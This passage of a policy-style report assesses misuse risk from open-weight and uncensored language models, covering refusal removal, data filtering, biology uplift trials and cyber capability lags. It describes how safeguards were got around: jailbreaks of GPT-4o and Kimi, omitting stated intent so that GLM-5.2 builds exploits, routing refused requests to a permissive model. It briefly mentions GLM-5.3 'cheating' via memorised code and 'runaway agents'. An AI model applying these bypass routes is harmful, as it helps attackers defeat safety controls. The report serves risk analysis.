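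The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. The claim may be true, but nobody can look up the conversation to check. By contrast, when people used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, Anthropic could find the accounts, ban them and report them. Published cases of misuse will therefore involve closed models more often, even if criminals use open and closed models equally.

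### Why so little harm was traced to them

By the end of 2025, people had known how to remove refusals cheaply for more than two years and had downloaded uncensored text models tens of millions of times. Criminals were selling chatbots built on some of them. Yet apart from sexual imagery, investigators had traced little serious harm to uncensored models. There are four plausible explanations, and they lead to very different predictions.

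The uncensored models may have been too weak to help cause a catastrophe. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about eight billion parameters, small enough for a good home graphics card and far below the best open models of the time. Removing such a model's refusals lets it help with an attack but doesn't make it more capable. If so, the lack of catastrophic attacks would end once people can easily run uncensored versions of much better models.

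Alternatively, writing may never have been the hard part. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued this about spam, and it applies to other crimes too. A fraudster still has to get past the filters and move the money, and a would-be poisoner has to obtain the ingredients. If so, a better model would improve the text but add little harm, at least until models can do the other steps themselves.

Criminals may also not have needed open models, because closed ones were more capable and often easy enough to trick. Cisco's program had got past most of GPT-4o's refusals, and WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. Some offenders may turn to open models only when closed ones fail them. On one cybercrime forum, for example, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the removal program.

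Finally, the harm may have happened without anyone tracing it to a model, as could easily be the case with phishing.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Likely effect of better open models |
|---|---|---|
| The models were too weak | With a stronger unguarded model, people complete harmful tasks more often | Harm rises |
| Writing wasn't the hard part | People produce better plans and messages but succeed no more often | Little change |
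| Closed models were easier | Offenders move to open models after closed services ban them | Harm rises once closed services tighten |
| Nobody could see the use | Seized computers hold uncensored models in cases that nobody had linked to AI | Existing harm grows unseen |

The fourth explanation could easily account for missing reports of fraud, and police could test it by checking a random sample of seized computers. But it can't explain the absence of a mass poisoning or an epidemic, because people would notice the victims whatever tool the attacker had used. That leaves the other three explanations for the absence of such attacks, and experiments that give people an unguarded model can distinguish the first from the second.

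The removal program also makes it unlikely that a shortage of uncensored models kept misuse rare. Thousands were already on Hugging Face before the program appeared, so any rise in misuse after November 2025 would be better evidence about the models' abilities than about their supply.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Because a model's refusals come off this easily, a developer can try to make sure the model has no dangerous knowledge. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose what it knows about a subject, but it has a poor record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the most durable methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining (small adjustments of the weights) when outside researchers attack them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that people can reverse unlearning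 with fewer than 100 examples. The knowledge seems to stay in the model after unlearning.

Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. A simple program flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

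Models trained on data filtered to remove material about dangerous biology did badly on questions about that subject, but matched unfiltered models on everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

This is the best result so far for a lasting safeguard in a text model, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of a set of four-choice questions, where guessing would get a quarter right, so the filter had to keep out only a modest amount of knowledge. The questions also covered harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of 10,000 steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's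 main difficulty may be collecting the right text to train on, but nobody knows how hard that is.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool would, their models could answer questions about it. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. A filtered model may still be worse than an unfiltered one at finding and judging sources, just as a person who doesn't know a subject is worse at this than one who does. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

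Filtering has had mixed results outside that experiment. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who tested OpenAI's gpt-oss found one version of filtering ineffective for that model. Developers of biology models, which work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text, rely heavily on filtering. Evo 2's training data, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody can say how much the filter had limited those abilities, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

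A newer method trains a model against unwanted knowledge while it is still learning everything else. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medical research as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. However, the model had only a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3, and removing all medical knowledge for safety would make little sense in a real product.

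The main difficulty with filtering training data for computer security is that attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. A model that has never read about software flaws can neither exploit nor fix them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering such dual-use information is hard to get right, but still considers it safer than relying on safeguards added later. For closed models, the paper suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. A developer that publishes weights can't do the same, since any trusted user could leak the full version, as someone did with LLaMA.

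Buyers and regulators would also struggle to check a developer's claim that its safeguards last. Earlier studies each used different attacks and measures, so their results couldn't be compared. *TamperBench* (2026) responded to this problem by testing 21 open models against nine kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes before release to see what it could do.

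Even a perfect training-data filter would protect only the models whose developers used it. People have already downloaded Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, which retain whatever they learned, and an attacker who finds that one company's new model lacks the knowledge they want can download another company's.

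## Experiments on whether an unguarded model helps an attacker

An uncensored model helps an attacker only if it is more useful to them than a search engine. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes as measuring how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. The best-known studies concern biology, the subject of the most serious warnings of 2023.

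### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind, often novices or people with some scientific training. They assign participants to groups at random, because the keenest might all pick the model if they could choose. Every group gets the same task, but only one gets the model. Ideally, whoever marks the results doesn't know which group each participant was in.

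The task may be to write a plan or to do laboratory work with safe materials. Plans are much cheaper to test, but a plan that impresses an expert may still fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out.

The control group should have internet access but no model. Suppose 30 out of 100 people with only an uncensored model write a workable plan, compared with 5 out of 100 with only the ordinary version, which keeps refusing. If 28 out of 100 people with a search engine would also have succeeded, the uncensored model adds only two successes per 100 people, a difference that could be due to chance, even though people using it succeeded six times as often as those using the ordinary version. Without the internet-only group, the added risk could be anything from none to 30 in 100.

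A control group that uses the web without AI is hard to arrange because search engines now show AI summaries. Researchers have to block these, so they compare the model with a version of the web that most people no longer use. This suits a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's, which is set at 2021, but it may overstate how much one more model adds today.

### The MIT exercise with Llama 2

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied what would happen if a developer published the weights of a very capable model with excellent safeguards. No such model existed, so they simulated one with Llama 2. They asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists who were open about their intentions. Llama 2's safeguards were imperfect, but they would catch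 requests this blatant, much as a future model's better safeguards would catch subtler ones.

The participants tried to find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose it because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so a real release would probably fail. Each participant questioned two versions of the model side by side, Meta's chat version and an uncensored copy nicknamed "Spicy", and could also search the web.

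Meta's version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information they needed, though one came very close. Invented references and other errors wasted a good deal of their time. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful than Meta's version. The researchers could get all of the information from Spicy in less than an hour by asking the right questions and ignoring its mistakes.

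Kapoor and colleagues had objected that the study didn't compare the model with the internet, and they were right. Every participant had both models and the web, so the study couldn't show what the same people would have found with the web alone. The researchers' own quick run is even weaker evidence, because anyone who can spot the model's errors already knows most of the answers. The exercise mainly showed that a model will answer once its refusals are removed, which few people disputed.

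Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that they weren't claiming the information was otherwise unattainable, only that a model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is plausible, since people abandon projects that look too difficult. But it is a claim about saving time and effort, and including a group with only internet access would have been a good way to test it.

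They wrote that current models "arguably" hadn't crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." They gave no date, so nobody can score this as a prediction. Further training on virology papers hadn't appreciably improved Spicy, so the case for future danger depended on base models getting better.

CBS News reports that in September 2026 the AI security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and got it to produce material on terrorism and biological weapons. Like a refusal test, this shows what the model would write, but not how much of that material a reader could have found by searching.

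RAND and OpenAI had already included the missing internet-only group in their studies of written attack plans. In OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions using either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but both gains were small enough that they could have been due to chance. OpenAI gave participants a version of GPT-4 with weaker refusals. RAND's participants used ordinary public models, whose refusals hindered them, so RAND's result is weaker evidence of what an uncensored model could do.

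### OpenAI trains its own model for harm

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers simulated an attacker by training the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes this method, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they rewarded the model for success on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles.

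According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the deliberately trained version of the larger model fell short of OpenAI's own "high" level of danger in both fields. That version also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "high".

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already matched or nearly matched its score. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. Both results contributed to the decision to publish.

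The exercise was much closer to a real attack than a refusal test is, because OpenAI assumed the safeguards would fail and measured the model's underlying ability. Few criminals could match the company's training tools, so it probably overestimated the danger from most attackers. It may not have overestimated the danger from the best-equipped ones, because the weights stay public while training methods and the tools people attach to models improve. The August 2025 estimate is therefore a worst case only for about that time. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it compared the model with other open models, a moving baseline that lets total risk rise gradually.

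OpenAI, too, tested what the model could do rather than how much it helped people. The test scores can't show whether a novice would understand the model's advice, notice its errors or manage the physical work.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques.

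The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Both groups attempted five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. They had safety training and a well-stocked laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

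These models were closed, but they were a reasonable stand-in for unguarded open ones because their developers' safety filters were off and they included o3, which had outscored the harm-trained version of gpt-oss. Switching off filters doesn't remove trained refusals, though a question about laboratory technique should be less likely to trigger one than a request from a self-declared terrorist.

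The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had expected a very different result, as had the biology experts and experienced forecasters who made predictions in a companion study.

| | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
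| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both sets of expectations were that the models would more than double people's success. Neither that increase nor the expected overall level of success occurred. The result should lower confidence in expert guesses about how much models help novices, including the guesses behind some of the warnings.

The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because too few people finished. If access to models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. It would have missed even a rise to about 17% roughly a quarter of the time.

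The partial results looked better for the models. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but comparing many outcomes often produces one or two significant results by chance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached that stage. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who gets ahead at an early stage tends to stay ahead.

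### What "1.4 times" means

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. After adjusting for task difficulty and individual ability, they estimated that a language model would help with a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose 20 out of 100 people can complete such a task with the internet alone. On this estimate, about 28 would complete it with a model. The interval means that, if the calculation's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 15 and 52. A figure below 20 would mean that the models made people less likely to succeed, for instance by giving bad advice. On the same calculation, there is an 85.5% chance that models help at all. A modest benefit is the best guess and no benefit is quite possible, but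 a tenfold gain on a typical task looks very unlikely.

The researchers estimated that success at all three core tasks was 1.32 times as likely with the model. Applying the 1.42 to each task separately would have made it nearly three times as likely. One likely reason for the difference is that the people who succeed at one task are often the same people who succeed at the next.

Even a modest multiplier could matter for a harm as large as a biological attack, but nobody has shown that gains in a student laboratory carry over to attacks. They may not, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks instead of a complete project. On the other hand, a determined attacker isn't limited to eight weeks of half-days and can study at home, which the trial prohibited.

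### Why the models helped so little

Participants' accounts suggest that the models helped least with the most physical work. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the trial, those with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

The models also often recommended the wrong materials in one of the harder tasks. People with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to have ordered the right ones. An experienced biologist might have caught the errors.

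The way people used the models may explain part of the problem. Everyone had four hours of training in using the models beforehand, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. More practice or better software might therefore help even if the models did not improve. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at the cell task, which is some evidence against this explanation.

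The trial also bears on Amodei's forecast. Participants had access to models including Claude Opus 4, and in May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that this model would significantly help people with a basic technical education. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Hong's results suggest that any such help was far from enough to make most beginners competent virologists. The results don't rule out that it doubled the small number who succeed, which a company might reasonably call significant. Anthropic's caution was defensible given what it knew, but the trial doesn't support the claim that models had definitely crossed the threshold by then.

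Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial studied beginners using general chatbots in the summer of 2025. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial, which did not test specialised biology tools.

### Scientists who used Claude

By September 2026, there was also evidence about people who were not beginners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people it identifies as working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm, and the same research might lead to a vaccine or a medicine. The company was worried by the combination of subject, institution and concealment. In all five cases, the researchers had got around its ban on use from their regions, and one case involved a project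 planned for a military research institute.

Anthropic's safeguards had mixed success. A filter blocked requests for help with a funding application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. In a second case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was limited and mostly clerical.

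The other three researchers met little resistance. One got the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete funding application for virus research in about an hour. The other two worked on toxins, and the filter mostly let them continue. Anthropic intended this, because the filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction. Blocking everything a skilled person might misuse would also block much medical work.

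The press made the disclosure sound both more alarming and more tentative than it was. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* put weapons development in the headline, although Anthropic had made no claim about the scientists' purpose. The article also quoted the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but couldn't show that anyone would use that capability for weapons. Anthropic had written that about laboratory evaluations. It had presented the cases as evidence of what people try to do in the real world, which evaluations can't show.

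The cases don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the scientists would have got without Claude. They had training, colleagues and in some cases access to high-security laboratories. Drafting a funding application in an hour saves time, but an experienced virologist could have written one anyway. Anthropic said the cases weren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

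They do show demand, and how people respond to a refusal. The funding application that Anthropic blocked had come through a service that resold access to dozens of life scientists. Its operators built a system that sent a competitor's more permissive model any request Claude was likely to refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but they were back within days. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor's model, but an open-weight model could serve the same purpose, and no company could ban its users. This supports the view that some people will turn to open models as closed services tighten their rules.

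Anthropic sells closed models, and it concluded that the safest way to offer advanced biology skills is through programmes for vetted users, which open release makes impossible. Because this conclusion suits its business, there is more reason to be cautious about its interpretation than to doubt the facts it reported, several of which reflect badly on its own safeguards.

### Skilled users and newer models

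The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study seemed to gain more than the students, perhaps because a trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question. But experts could also gain less, since they have less left to learn. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with a Claude model, against 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, although the graders didn't consider any of the plans fully workable. This is the clearest sign of uplift so far, but it comes from a developer's test of written plans. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial like Hong's with experienced biologists.

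Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence for its current models is no longer certain.

The evidence on novices is also going out of date quickly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If so, open models caught up with those in Hong's trial sometime between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. The trial is therefore a fair guide to what a beginner could do with an uncensored model from about that period, but not with the strongest ones released since.

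Repeating Hong's experiment would be slow and expensive. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubling in the share of participants who finish, from 6.6%, would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong had. The models would be out of date before anyone published the results. Researchers could get an answer from fewer people by deciding in advance to measure how far each participant gets, instead of counting only those who finish.

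## How close open models are to the danger thresholds

Most of the evidence about the open models of 2026 comes from testing a model by itself on a set of computer tasks, because this takes only weeks, unlike a trial such as Hong's. These tests show how far open models trail closed ones, which is directly relevant to the conditional warnings of 2023. Developers of closed models have announced when they thought a model might have reached a dangerous level. Adding the lag to those dates gives a rough estimate of when an open model would reach that level.

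### How many months behind

Testers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the closed model it matches. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

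These scores have margins of error of several points, so Epoch repeats each comparison many times on resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the repeats. Epoch applied this generous rule to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

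Epoch's earlier estimate of the gap between open and closed models, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch says its later estimate of four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. Open models may do worse on private benchmarks because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

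Estimates for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on the test used. The blogger yaroslavvb used a public index of difficult benchmarks in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI chose its own benchmarks, including a software test that it keeps private. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

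| Tester | Skill | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

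Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. This result fits Epoch's suspicion about public benchmarks.

### The British and American cyber tests

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models of February at every level of difficulty.

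The simulated attacks are longer. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, did worse here than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been among the leaders in cyber skills.

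Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models it had tested in 2025. It gave more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks. It thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The two strongest closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that the narrower gap didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

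CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that required building an exploit (a working method of attacking a known flaw), so an attacker can get around refusals by leaving out the purpose.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, to measure how far each model got towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It never reached the last stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models reached that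 stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, TechInformed reports. Kimi K3 did complete one of ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and it didn't refuse any of the offensive work.

### GLM-5.3

In July 2026, the best open model was well behind at turning software flaws into attacks. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. So a base model's ability at release is a poor guide to what someone with enough computing power can later train it to do.

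Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and concluded that it had crossed an important threshold in cyber ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. On this one benchmark, an open model had matched one of April's big jumps in about four months.

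GLM-5.3 did less well on Anthropic's exploit test, taking full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, though GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Working with human researchers, it also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read a visitor's files. Anthropic then removed the model's refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal work.

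Two outside groups reached more moderate conclusions. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the company had seen similar skill in closed models since GPT-5.2, eight months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate, based on an index of cyber benchmarks, that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models.

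Epoch's estimate covers more benchmarks than Anthropic's comparison and is probably a better guide to cyber skill overall. Anthropic's comparison matters because it covers exploit building, the skill in which Kimi K3 was furthest behind a month earlier.

### When an open model should have arrived

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. It first did so in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

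For biology, Epoch's lag estimates of three, four and six months suggest that open models would match the general ability of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's first "High" model, between mid-October 2025 and mid-January 2026. The closest scores on Epoch's index for checking this are 147.3 for o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", and 150.0 for GPT-5, which came out three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The open Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in late January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. An open model therefore seems to have reached ChatGPT agent's general ability between January and April 2026, somewhat later than the average lag would suggest. The margins of error of all four models overlap, so it could have happened earlier.

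For cyber, the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025 implies that open models would match GPT-5.3-Codex between August and December 2026. Using AISI's newer lag of four to seven months would be circular, because the four-month figure came partly from comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, about seven weeks before the start of the predicted range, and matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated networks it matched only an older model. If Epoch's lag for GLM-5.3 is counted back from that model's August release, it gives January or February 2026, around when GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

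| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first treats a model as "High" | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Lag added | 3 to 6 months (Epoch, general ability) | 6 to 10 months (AISI, 2025 models) |
| Expected arrival of an open model | October 2025 to January 2026 | August to December 2026 |
| Open models with matching scores | January to April 2026 | June to August 2026 |

The cyber result is much firmer than the biology one because testers compared the models on cyber tasks. The biology result relies on Epoch's index of general ability, which can be a poor guide to knowledge of viruses. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 on the index, less than o3, yet Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's comparable danger level. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B beat that score in July 2025. Using Anthropic's cautious judgment instead of OpenAI's would put the date when an open model caught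 up about six months earlier.

CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, and found that it answered more of them than American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't establish how close the model is to the danger thresholds either.

### What a matching score leaves out

OpenAI made both "High" decisions as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. An open model that matches either one has therefore reached a level that OpenAI considered possibly, but not definitely, dangerous.

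The cyber tests are also easier than real attacks. AISI's networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed reports the same of the network that Kimi K3 broke through, which also contained a path deliberately left for the attacker to find. A real company might have noticed the intrusion early.

A model can look better at finding flaws than it is if it remembers the original code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model used code it had reproduced from memory. A model that remembers the original can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't reveal a real flaw, which is already in the version it remembers. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects estimates of ability more than estimates of how far open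 models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch's test with the Firefox browser is closer to real use. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, so for a while anyone can study a flaw that most users' browsers still have. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and the victim would have to click only once. The fix reveals where the flaw is, so the test measures the model's skill at exploiting flaws more than at finding them.

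Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says that much of the danger lies in the surrounding software that lets a model run code and act by itself. Better software could make a model more dangerous long after its release, without any change to its weights.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips, but using a large open model through a hosting company is cheap. AISI put the price of a long network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Criminals can easily afford these prices, so the cost of chips matters mainly to attackers who don't want a hosting company watching them. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year. If that also holds for cyber skills, a home computer could run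 a model comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex by about February 2027.

### Who thinks the threshold has been crossed

*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI was still saying that open models could "soon" have the strongest cyber abilities. In July, Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might stop releasing open models as the models "approach" the cyber and biological risks of Mythos. By October, Anthropic was saying that an open model had crossed a cyber threshold.

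Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, got working exploits out of it, and so did Epoch, which sells no competing models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as "High" by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No one has shown that GLM-5.3 can do this, since the tests had no defenders. A model can also qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. GLM-5.3 comes close to that and may already meet it, though people still directed some of the work.

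Critics of Anthropic's position mostly dispute what should follow from such results. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers wouldn't stop people elsewhere from getting equally capable models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders, and points out that his company used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's runaway agents. In his view, a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls that claim overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

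The Firefox result supports Papadatos on this point. In those cases the defenders had already found and fixed the flaw, and a better model wouldn't have helped them find it sooner. They needed to get the update to users before someone with GLM-5.3 and $1,000 could use the fix to work out an attack.

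## Criminal and state use of open text models

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, but by autumn 2026 attackers were using open models against real, defended networks, and some of the attacks succeeded. Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which security companies, AI developers and government agencies describe what they have observed.

### How investigators identify the model

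A security company learns about attacks from the software it runs on customers' computers and from break-ins that victims hire it to investigate. Its analysts compare the traces an attack leaves with those of earlier attacks. If the servers or malware match, the analysts attribute the attack to a group they already track and say how confident they are.

The traces of an attack rarely show which language model the attacker used, because the model runs on the attacker's side and the victim's computer receives only ordinary commands. Investigators mostly find out when attackers are careless. After a hacker stole data from South Korean financial companies in autumn 2026, the security company CrowdStrike found AI session histories in folders the hacker had left open on the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. Researchers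 never found out which model attackers used in a campaign against organisations in Taiwan, according to the magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*.

Developers of closed models have logs to search, so the published record probably undercounts open models.

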